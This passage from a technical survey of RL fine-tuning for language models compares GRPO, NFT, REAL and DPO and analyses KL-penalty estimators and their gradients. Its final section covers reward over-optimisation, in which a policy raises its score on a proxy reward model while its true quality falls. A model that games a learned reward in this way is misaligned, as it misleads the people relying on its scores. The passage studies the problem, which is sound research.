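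Ratios for whole completions are very noisy. If the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.6, so weights of 5 and 1/5 are both common. PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio for each token and clip it. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2 if the completion's advantage (the reward minus the baseline, after any rescaling) is positive, or falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. Both measures bias the gradient, because a token's own ratio ignores how earlier tokens have changed the chance of reaching that point in the text, and clipping discards some tokens.

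The effect on individual tokens is usually small. In the GRPO training that Zhai and colleagues measured, over 99% of tokens had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and clipping removed about 0.3% of tokens. Tokens in correct completions whose ratio had fallen below 0.8 received an average weight of 0.69, while tokens in wrong completions whose ratio had risen above 1.2 received 1.36. Zhai and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because the tokens in correct completions that the policy has become less likely to produce get the least weight, and a few tokens in wrong completions can dominate an update.

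Their description is accurate, but the ratio also corrects for the lag between the sampler and the current policy. If the policy now produces a token 1.4 times as often as the sampler did, the samples contain too few examples of it, and the ratio compensates by weighting each one by 1.4. Dropping the ratio, as REAL and the squared loss do, makes the updates steadier, but they no longer follow the gradient of expected reward under the current policy.

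### Negative-aware fine-tuning

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from supervised learning and arrives at GRPO's update. Its method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), imitates correct completions, as rejection fine-tuning does, but also learns from wrong ones.

Let p be the sampler's success rate on a prompt. A checker splits the sampler into a distribution over correct completions, μ⁺, and one over wrong completions, μ⁻:

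μ = p · μ⁺ + (1 − p) · μ⁻

The aim is to train the policy to match μ⁺. If π takes the place of μ⁺, the equation also defines an implied model of the failures:

π⁻ = ( μ − p · π ) / (1 − p)

No second network is necessary, because π⁻ is a formula in the policy's probabilities and the sampler's stored ones. NFT then applies maximum likelihood twice, fitting π to the correct completions and π⁻ to the wrong ones. After subtracting log μ, which doesn't depend on the policy, the loss is

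−log w for a correct completion

−log[ (1 − p · w) / (1 − p) ] for a wrong one

where w = π/μ as before. On a wrong completion, a lower w raises π⁻ and lowers the loss, so the policy learns to avoid it.

Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and capacity, training on the failures alone would give π = μ⁺. The proof assumes that π⁻ is a probability distribution, with no negative values. With a deterministic checker, the loss on failures doesn't enforce this, because it doesn't depend on the values of π⁻ for correct completions. Any policy that never produces a wrong completion minimises this loss, including one that always gives the same correct answer. The term for correct completions fixes the proportions among them, so μ⁺ is the only minimum of the full loss. It is also the minimum of rejection fine-tuning on the same samples.

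The proof of equality with GRPO takes a few lines. Suppose that a fraction p̂ of the completions in a group are correct. The rewards have mean p̂ and standard deviation √(p̂(1 − p̂)), so GRPO's standardised advantages are

correct: (1 − p̂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)) = √((1 − p̂)/p̂)

wrong: −p̂ / √(p̂(1 − p̂)) = −√(p̂/(1 − p̂))

For NFT, differentiate minus the loss with respect to w, with p̂ as the estimate of p:

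correct: 1/w

wrong: −p̂ / (1 − p̂ · w)

On fresh samples w = 1, and the gradient of w equals the gradient of log π, so the weights on ∇ log π are 1 and −p̂/(1 − p̂). NFT also multiplies each prompt's loss by a factor that the developer chooses. If that factor is √((1 − p̂)/p̂), the weights become √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)), the same as GRPO's. In practice both methods work token by token. Every token's ratio is 1 on fresh samples, so the updates still match if both methods sum or average over tokens in the same way.

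If two of eight completions are correct, the success rate p̂ is 0.25. GRPO and NFT both then give each correct completion a weight of √3 ≈ 1.732 and each wrong one a weight of −1/√3 ≈ −0.577.

The derivation yields the ratio between the two weights, but their overall size comes from a factor chosen to match GRPO's. With the factor 1 − p̂, which Chen and colleagues used in their main runs, NFT instead matches Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their suggestion that the result partly justifies GRPO's standardisation, previously only an empirical technique, therefore seems too generous.

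### Why so many losses agree on fresh samples

The match between NFT and GRPO is one case of a more general equivalence. On fresh samples, ∇ log π averages to zero over all completions. If a completion is correct with probability p, the average over wrong completions is therefore −p/(1 − p) times the average over correct ones. So lowering the probability of wrong completions moves the parameters, on average, in exactly the same direction as raising the probability of correct ones.

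If a loss gives every correct completion the weight a and every wrong one the weight −b, its average gradient is (a + b) times the plain policy gradient for that prompt. For two correct completions out of eight, and a true success rate of 0.25, the weights at the first step are:

| Method | Each correct completion | Each wrong completion | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
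| GRPO, and NFT with the matching factor | 1.732 | −0.577 | 2.309 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Logistic loss on log-ratios against the sampler, β = 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| REAL at temperature 1 | 1/3 | −1/7 | 0.476 |

REAL's weights follow from its softmax. All scores start at zero, so every term inside its two logarithms equals 1. The logarithm for correct completions has two completion terms plus the anchor, which sum to 3, so each correct completion has a weight of 1/3. The logarithm for wrong completions has six plus the anchor, so each wrong completion has a weight of 1/7. Both weights double at the temperature of 0.5 that Zhai and colleagues use. REAL also averages log-ratios over tokens, so the average direction of its update differs from the other method's unless that method averages in the same way.

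REAL also differs when the completions in a group all pass or all fail. If all eight fail, GRPO gives each completion a weight of zero and NFT skips the prompt, while REAL gives each completion a weight of −1/9.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between rejection fine-tuning and RL largely to supervised learning's inability to use negative feedback. But on fresh samples, the wrong completions add no new direction to the update on average. They can make the update less noisy and change how much each prompt counts, and both effects may matter a good deal with 16 completions per prompt. Any further benefit must come from steps where the samples are no longer fresh.

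### Where NFT and GRPO part

NFT's runs split each batch of samples into 16 parts and take a gradient step on each. Strictly, the equality holds only for the first step. After that, the two methods give different weights to the same token. The table shows the weight on ∇ log π for two correct completions out of eight, with a clipping range of 0.2 for GRPO and the matching factor √((1 − p̂)/p̂) for NFT:

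| Token's ratio, policy to sampler | Correct, GRPO | Correct, NFT | Wrong, GRPO | Wrong, NFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.732 | 0 | −0.247 |
| 0.9 | 1.559 | 1.732 | −0.520 | −0.503 |
| 1 | 1.732 | 1.732 | −0.577 | −0.577 |
| 1.1 | 1.905 | 1.732 | −0.635 | −0.635 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.732 | −0.866 | −0.866 |

On correct completions, NFT works like ordinary supervised training, and its update does not depend on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. On wrong completions, NFT's update shrinks gradually as the token becomes less likely, whereas GRPO's stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

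When the ratio w rises on a wrong completion, NFT matches GRPO only because of a safeguard. NFT's loss contains log(1 − p̂ · w), which is undefined once w reaches 1/p̂. If 15 of 16 completions are correct, a ratio of 1.07 is already too large. NFT therefore puts a floor under the ratio π⁻/μ but still lets the gradient through. The default floor of 1, which the table assumes, reproduces GRPO's weight. A floor near zero puts a much heavier penalty on tokens whose probability has risen, and this lowered accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests.

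Neither the proof nor the runs include a KL penalty. Adding the same separate penalty term to both methods would keep their updates equal on fresh samples, but μ⁺ would no longer minimise NFT's loss.

### Standardised rewards and the KL coefficient

GRPO's original form does have a KL penalty, and standardisation changes its strength from prompt to prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that GRPO standardises the reward but adds the penalty as a separate, unstandardised term. Writing σ for the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, the policy is in effect maximising

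E[r]/σ − β · KL

For a fixed σ, multiplying the objective by σ gives E[r] − βσ · KL and doesn't change which policy is best, so the effective KL coefficient is βσ. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ is 0.5 at a success rate of 0.5 but about 0.1 at a success rate of 0.01 or 0.99, so the penalty is about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on a very hard or very easy prompt.

Small groups soften this effect. The lowest nonzero success rate in a group of eight is 1/8, so the standard deviation of the group's rewards is at least 0.33 unless they are all equal. On average over the possible groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward's gradient by about 2.6 when the true success rate is 0.01 and 1.9 when it is 0.5. The formula for very large groups gives 10 and 2.

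The success rate also changes as the policy improves, so the effective coefficient changes during training and the target is not fixed in advance. For very large groups, one can solve for a success rate at which the reward, the penalty and σ balance. With a base success rate of 0.2 and β = 1, this rate is 0.68, compared with 0.405 for the ordinary target.

Methods that subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising avoid the problem, because the division then applies to both the reward and the penalty. Liu and colleagues list PPO and its relatives in this group. Dr. GRPO also avoids the problem, because it does not divide.

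### Three estimators of the KL penalty

So far the KL penalty has been exact. In practice, code estimates it from samples, and the usual ways of doing so can give the wrong gradient. Three estimators that John Schulman popularised in a blog post are in common use. For a completion sampled from the policy, let u = π0(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = (log u)² / 2

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log-ratio from the background section, whose average is the KL divergence. k3 adds u − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so its average is also the KL divergence. Unlike k1, it is never negative, and it usually varies less. k2 is biased, though only slightly when the two models are close. For the even-split policy above, k1 is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, and k3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true value, while k2 averages 0.73.

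Good estimates of a value don't guarantee good estimates of its gradient. The KL depends on the policy in two ways, since the policy determines both which completions appear and the number attached to each. For an unbiased estimator k,

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ log π]

Putting k in the loss and differentiating it gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not pass through random sampling. The second term alone results when k is put in the reward as a fixed number. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and published algorithms differentiate a KL estimate in the loss.

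For k1, the first term is zero, as the background section showed for a penalty folded into the reward. Putting k1 in the reward is therefore correct. Putting it in the loss applies no penalty on average, and the base model's probability drops out of the gradient of each individual sample.

Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π0) · ∇ log π, which is k1 times ∇ log π. So k2 in the loss has the right gradient on fresh samples although it gets the value wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to k1 in the reward. Expanding the square at the start of this section leads to the same place:

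( s − r + c )² / (2β) = β · k2 − (r − c) · log π + terms without π

The squared loss is thus reward-weighted log-likelihood plus k2 as the penalty.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Its gradient is (1 − u) · ∇ log π, and averaging over the policy's samples gives the gradient of KL(π0, π), with the models in the opposite order. The gradients in the even-split example, again with respect to the log-odds of B, show how much this matters:

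| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ∇KL(π, π0), correct | 0.55 |
| k1 in the loss | zero | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | ∇KL(π, π0), correct | 0.55 |
| k3 in the loss | ∇KL(π0, π) | 0.40 |
| k3 in the reward | ∇KL(π, π0) − ∇KL(π0, π) | 0.15 |

When the policy is close to the base model, k3 in the loss is a good approximation, since its weight, 1 − u, is close to k1's weight, −log u, when u is close to 1. But when the policy produces a text a thousand times as often as the base model does, k1's weight is 6.9 and k3's is just under 1. When it produces a text a thousand times less often, the weights are −6.9 and −999. Liu and colleagues warn of both a weak penalty on text that has become much more likely under the policy and sudden large updates on text that has become very unlikely. Because the policy rarely produces the unlikely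 text, most batches would not include these large updates.

With k3 in the loss, the best policy for a given reward is no longer the base model reweighted by exp(r/β). Tang and Munos give it as β · π0/(λ − r), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the usual prompt with a base success rate of 0.2, the two optima succeed at these rates:

| β | Intended penalty | k3 in the loss |
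|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.812 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 |

At small β, the failure rate under k3 is roughly proportional to β, while under the intended penalty it shrinks exponentially. The same β can therefore restrain the model noticeably more under k3. Tang and Munos confirmed the shift in target in simulations with 100 possible outputs. More samples per update brought the correct estimators closer to π*, but k3 in the loss converged to the other optimum.

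k3 in the reward is the worst of the five. The policy can make KL(π, π0) − KL(π0, π) as negative as it likes by giving up text that the base model writes, because KL(π0, π) then grows without limit while KL(π, π0) stays small. A penalty of this kind can end up encouraging drift.

These results treat the completion as a single decision. Most code instead sums a separate loss for each token, and Tang and Munos show that this omits part of the gradient even when each token's estimate is correct. An early token affects which texts can follow, and so affects the later divergences, but its own loss doesn't include this effect. For example, if the first token commits the model to a solution method that the base model handles very differently, the penalty should discourage that token, but a sum of per-token k2 losses doesn't. The full gradient multiplies each token's ∇ log π by the sum of the log-ratios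 from that token onwards.

Stale samples cause one more error. With k1 in the reward, the penalty gets the same importance ratio and clipping as the reward, but Liu and colleagues note that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the ratio. For k2, this omission produces a hybrid of a policy gradient for the reward and a regression for the penalty, and its optimum generally matches neither method's.

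### Training runs with each estimator

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The runs were on-policy, with five completions per prompt, a leave-one-out baseline and the starting model as the reference.

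With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen did so at some of the larger values. At β = 0.05 Qwen performed about as well as it did without a penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages to zero. The instability probably arises because the term subtracts β from the weight of every sampled completion, an effect that cancels only over many samples. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, unstandardised weights of 0.75 and −0.25 become −0.25 and −1.25 at β = 1, so the update lowers the probability of correct answers too. Liu and colleagues saw almost no difference between k1 in the loss and no penalty when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, so the noise isn't always harmful.

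k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse for both models at every β. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably, and in both cases smaller values of β gave higher accuracy. Shah and colleagues then compared these two configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

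| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

They also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for k3 as well as k1. After 150 steps with Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, every configuration with a correct gradient outperformed the one with k3 in the loss. Putting k1 in the reward worked best on mathematics, and putting k3 in both positions worked best on the science questions. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct predicted the inputs or outputs of code, training without a penalty outperformed every configuration with a penalty at β = 0.1.

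The penalty was more useful with stale samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although none of the four gradients is exact when the sampler lags. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss.

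Shah and colleagues conclude that configurations with unbiased gradients should be the default. The case against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward is strong, because the failures follow from the mathematics and appear in the runs. The advantage of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss is harder to interpret, because the comparison matches β but not the strength of the penalty. If k3 restrains the policy more at small β, as in the calculation above, and a stronger penalty lowers accuracy, some of the gap may come from penalty strength rather than bias. Shah and colleagues found a lower KL(π0, π) with k3 in the loss, which fits this explanation. But that is the quantity k3 minimises, and they say their measurements don't explain the difference in accuracy.

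Tang and Munos instead compared rewards at equal distances from the base model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss gave nearly the same reward at each KL as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the base model that the two orders of the KL hardly differed. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, which was large at the start. In that experiment, k3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended KL, the correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient for whole completions reduced it faster still.

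## Training runs that compare the two approaches

Many supervised losses and policy gradients make the same average update when the samples come from the current model, so any difference between the trained models should come from noise, from samples drawn from earlier versions of the model, or from how each loss weights prompts and tokens. Several groups have trained models both ways. Most used Qwen models and mathematics problems whose answers were checked automatically. They measured average accuracy on benchmarks such as MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and past papers from two American school contests, AIME and AMC.

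### Learning from wrong answers

Chen and colleagues compared NFT, which also learns from wrong answers, with rejection fine-tuning, which discards them, and with several forms of RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 questions with integer answers. In each of 320 rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions and then took 16 gradient steps. The strongest RL method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose answers all pass or all fail, and lets a token's probability rise further before clipping. No run had a KL penalty. The average accuracies over six benchmarks, in per cent, were:

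| Method | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| InfoNCA, in place of DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

All methods used the same data, code and learning rate, but GRPO ran for over 580 rounds because its rounds took less time. The 32B DAPO run also allowed texts twice as long as the other runs did.

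NFT's and DAPO's scores are too close to rank the two methods. Chen and colleagues repeated the 7B runs three or four times and plotted the spread of the accuracy curves, but their results table gives one number per method. On MATH500, where each model answered each question once, the standard error of a score near 80% is up to 1.8 points.

NFT's lead over rejection fine-tuning was larger, at 3.4 points for the 7B model and 6.4 for the 32B model. At 7B, about two fifths of the lead came from AMC 2023, and rejection fine-tuning did better on AIME 2024. At 32B, NFT was ahead on all six benchmarks.

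Chen and colleagues attribute NFT's lead to its training on wrong answers. But NFT also multiplied each prompt's loss by 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of correct answers, while rejection fine-tuning weighted all prompts equally. With these weights, the two methods give nearly the same average update on fresh samples, except on prompts that the model almost always solves. The gap must therefore come mostly from noise in finite samples or from the later steps of each round, when the samples are stale. Extra weight on hard questions raised accuracy in a separate test, so rejection fine-tuning may be able to do better than the run in the table.

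Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are, fell during rejection fine-tuning and rose with NFT and DAPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helped NFT. Even so, rejection fine-tuning alone achieved 83% of NFT's improvement for the 7B model and 78% for the 32B model.

Wrong answers made less difference in another set of runs. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000. The model wrote four answers per problem and earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tuned the settings of each method separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks:

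| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce (plain policy gradient) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ is rejection fine-tuning with PPO's importance ratio and clipping. This makes it identical to a clipped policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and no baseline, so it could equally be called RL. It ignores wrong answers but still beats ordinary rejection fine-tuning by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. GRPO, which does use wrong answers, adds only another 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the gap between rejection fine-tuning and GRPO in these runs therefore comes from the form of the loss. The improvement depended on clipping, because a version with the ratio but no clipping did worse than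 ordinary rejection fine-tuning.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds. Its entropy then fell quickly, and GRPO overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues also found that training on some wrong answers is harmful. Reinforce has no baseline, so when all four answers to a problem are wrong, it lowers the probability of all of them. GRPO gives such groups zero weight, which accounted for most of its advantage over Reinforce. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but this made little difference. Reinforce-Rej drops groups that are all wrong or all correct.

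A rough calculation shows why groups with only wrong answers could do harm. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 66% of groups of four contain no correct answer. At that success rate, the average gradient of a wrong answer is only a ninth the size of a correct answer's, and the rest of each wrong answer's gradient is noise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, also studied negative examples outside mathematics. They took the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts and measured, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the positive and negative parts of the loss would make those answers more or less likely. They averaged the results over three trials.

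In DPO training on general preference data, the preferred examples accounted for nearly all of the model's movement towards its final answers on prompts similar to the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred examples moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the rejected examples moved it away, and later these effects reversed. In PPO and GRPO, the effect of negative examples mostly opposed that of positive examples, which Wang and colleagues interpret as maintaining exploration. They also report that adjusting the weight on negative examples during training improved results on preference, reasoning and tool-use tasks.

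The PPO and GRPO finding is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, which implies that with fresh samples and 0/1 rewards, the two parts should on average push in the same direction on any one prompt. Clipping, repeated steps on one batch or finer-grained rewards could each make the directions differ, and the measurement doesn't separate these causes. It also treats the final model's answers as the goal whether or not they are good, so on its own it can't show which examples improved the model.

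### Classification against policy gradients

Zhai and colleagues tested REAL, their classification loss, against GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. GSPO is a policy gradient that computes one importance ratio per completion instead of one per token. They started from 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and trained them on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,300 mathematics problems. The 1.5B runs lasted 1,400 steps and the 7B runs 1,000. They also repeated the 1.5B comparison on the dataset that Chen and colleagues used. In the table of average accuracies over six benchmarks, an asterisk marks a figure copied from another paper:

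| Method | 1.5B, DeepScaleR | 1.5B, second dataset | 7B, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6* | 37.6* | 51.3* |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 47.3 | 59.2* |
| DAPO | 45.9 | 44.4 | 57.0* |
| GSPO | 51.9 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| REAL | 52.6 | 52.3 | 63.2 |

REAL has the highest average in each column, but most of its lead over GRPO and DAPO doesn't depend on classification. In the first column, GSPO, a policy-gradient method, is 6.0 points above DAPO, and REAL is 0.7 points above GSPO. GSPO and REAL both score whole completions instead of single tokens, which may matter more than whether the method uses a reward or a label.

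The version with plain binary cross-entropy is a purer test of classification. It reached 50.4% with the 1.5B model, 4.5 points above DAPO but 1.5 points below GSPO.

Zhai and colleagues think that binary cross-entropy performs worse than REAL partly because it lacks the anchor at zero. But binary cross-entropy does have this anchor. Its loss on a correct completion, −log σ(s̄/τ), equals log(1 + exp(−s̄/τ)), where the 1 is the anchor. Prompt weighting is another possible explanation. At the first step, cross-entropy multiplies the policy gradient by the same factor on every prompt. REAL's factor, at a temperature of 1, is 0.40 for a group with four correct answers out of eight and 0.63 for a group with one or seven. REAL therefore puts relatively more weight on prompts that the model rarely or nearly always solves.

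Some classification losses did worse even on fresh samples. Xiong and colleagues found that DPO on newly sampled pairs reached 48.8% with Qwen, 7.5 points below GRPO, though the DPO run used a different codebase. Chen and colleagues found InfoNCA unstable and had to add a supervised term. These results show no general advantage for classification, and the choice of loss matters a good deal.

Zhai and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to REAL, but it made little difference to accuracy, which was 52.6% without a penalty, 52.1% with one against the reference model and 51.9% with one against the previous policy. However, they don't state the coefficient or report how far each model moved, so the penalty may have been too weak to matter. They also measured only accuracy on mathematics, and a penalty could still have limited changes elsewhere.

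### Problems that these comparisons share

These mathematics runs provide little evidence about KL-penalised RL, because almost none of them used a KL penalty. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, only GRPO had one, with a coefficient of 0.001. The losses that Xiong and colleagues write down have no KL term. The runs therefore mostly compare supervised losses with unpenalised RL, whose objective has many optima and no single target distribution. Two models with the same accuracy could give different correct answers. A direct test would train one model with KL-penalised RL and another, at the same β, with a classification loss that uses log-ratios against the base model and has π* as its optimum. It would then compare the models' output distributions as well as their accuracy.

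Each of these three papers also promotes its own method, which ranks at or near the top. Developers know their own method best and may tune it more carefully than the baselines. At 7B, Zhai and colleagues trained only GSPO and REAL themselves, so REAL's reported 6.2-point lead over DAPO depends on a DAPO score from another paper, which may have used different code and settings.

The baselines vary too. DAPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points in Chen and colleagues' 7B runs and by 2.8 in Zhai and colleagues' runs on DeepScaleR, but lost to it by 2.9 on the second dataset. These swings are larger than REAL's lead over GSPO of 0.7 to 1.7 points. Zhai and colleagues don't report how much results vary across seeds. They report that a run at a temperature of 0.1 collapsed early, but list its accuracy as 52.3%, higher than the 51.5% at a temperature of 1. The score may come from a checkpoint before the collapse,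 in which case it measures the best point of an unstable run.

Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on MATH500 in Xiong and colleagues' tests and 69.0% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Xiong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Chen and colleagues sampled only from the more likely tokens during validation, which probably explains part of the difference. With Xiong and colleagues' sampling method, a model can gain accuracy just by concentrating probability on answers it already favoured.

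### Why online training beats offline training

Online training, where the model being trained writes the completions, usually beats offline training on a fixed set of human comparisons, although the two should give the same result under ideal conditions. Swamy and colleagues (2025) try to explain this difference in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

Offline DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The two-stage alternative fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then runs KL-penalised RL on that reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies, under three assumptions:

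- Optimisation is exact.
- The reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that a policy's log-probabilities can express.
- The set of available policies includes the best possible fits to the data.

A short proof shows that RL and DPO produce the same policy. Both methods search the same reward functions for the one that best explains the comparisons, so they find the same reward. The RL stage then picks the policy closest to the target distribution for that reward. Since that target is itself an available policy, RL returns it, and DPO returns the same one.

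The theorem holds regardless of which completions the data contain. But when the data omit some completions, many policies fit equally well, so online and offline training could have the same set of optima and still reach different ones.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, which learned to summarise forum posts. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. Both arms used the DPO loss with β = 0.05. In the online arm, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons picked the best and worst as a new pair. Sampling happened only once, before training, so this was not a continuous process. Win rates in per cent, over three seeds, were:

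| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same starting model and number of gradient steps, online training won by 6.4 points at 1.4B and 5.9 at 2.8B.

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations and found evidence against four:

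- **New information from online samples.** The reward model learned only from the original comparisons, so its labels contain no new information about human preferences.
- **Better regularisation towards the base model.** Both arms used the same regulariser. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO closed only part of the gap.
- **Easier optimisation.** Both arms used the same loss. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points.
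- **More varied data for reward models.** A gap remained when all the comparisons came from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the labeller.

The results do support the fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better than policies. Separate reward models predicted held-out human choices better than DPO policies did, and were better at picking good summaries from a batch. But this does not explain why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

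The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward function from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn the corresponding policy. RL then turns the learned reward into a policy, so the search covers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

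If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary. Online training scored 0.352 and offline training 0.354.

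Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and fresh samples should matter less for that reason alone. In the overlap test, the reward may have been too hard to learn for either method to improve much.

The experiment with the starting model's own summaries also suggests that fresh samples matter more than Swamy and colleagues say. Offline DPO trained on comparisons of those summaries reached a 56.8% win rate, and online DPO from the same starting model reached 58.8%. The online advantage fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is about the standard error of a single win rate on 600 posts. GPT-4o both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, which may have favoured offline DPO. The larger gap they cite, from 56.8% to 65.2%, comes from a run that started from the offline DPO model,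 so it had an extra stage of training and a KL anchor that had already moved away from the original model.

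## Experiments that vary the KL coefficient

In a β sweep, researchers train the same model several times and change only the KL coefficient, β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model and usually lowers the reward it reaches, as the formula for π* implies. The penalty's effect is harder to predict for things the reward doesn't measure, such as the true quality of the text, its variety, and the model's behaviour outside the trained task.

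### Over-optimised rewards

A policy's score on a learned reward can keep rising after its text has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for human labellers. The policy trained on a proxy, a second reward model that only approximated the gold one. As the policy moved away from the base model, its gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, they fitted the gain in gold score with

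gain = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. A policy therefore loses all of its gain once its KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL at the peak. If the best policy is 10 nats from the base model, one at 74 nats is no better than the base model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton then varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping it early would have. This fits the result for idealised training, which passes through the targets for larger values of β before reaching the target for its own β. The penalised runs also had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the penalty to zero in their other RL experiments.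 They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already limits each step away from the latest policy, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula describes models trained with DPO and similar losses, which use no separate reward model. Quality was measured by the win rate of the models' answers, as judged by GPT-4. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting the loss for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

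However, KL alone does not always determine true quality. In the gradient regularisation experiments described earlier, resetting the base model improved the true reward by more than lowering β did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it. Developers therefore can't use the formula to predict how much KL a particular dataset allows.

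### Large rewards at a small KL

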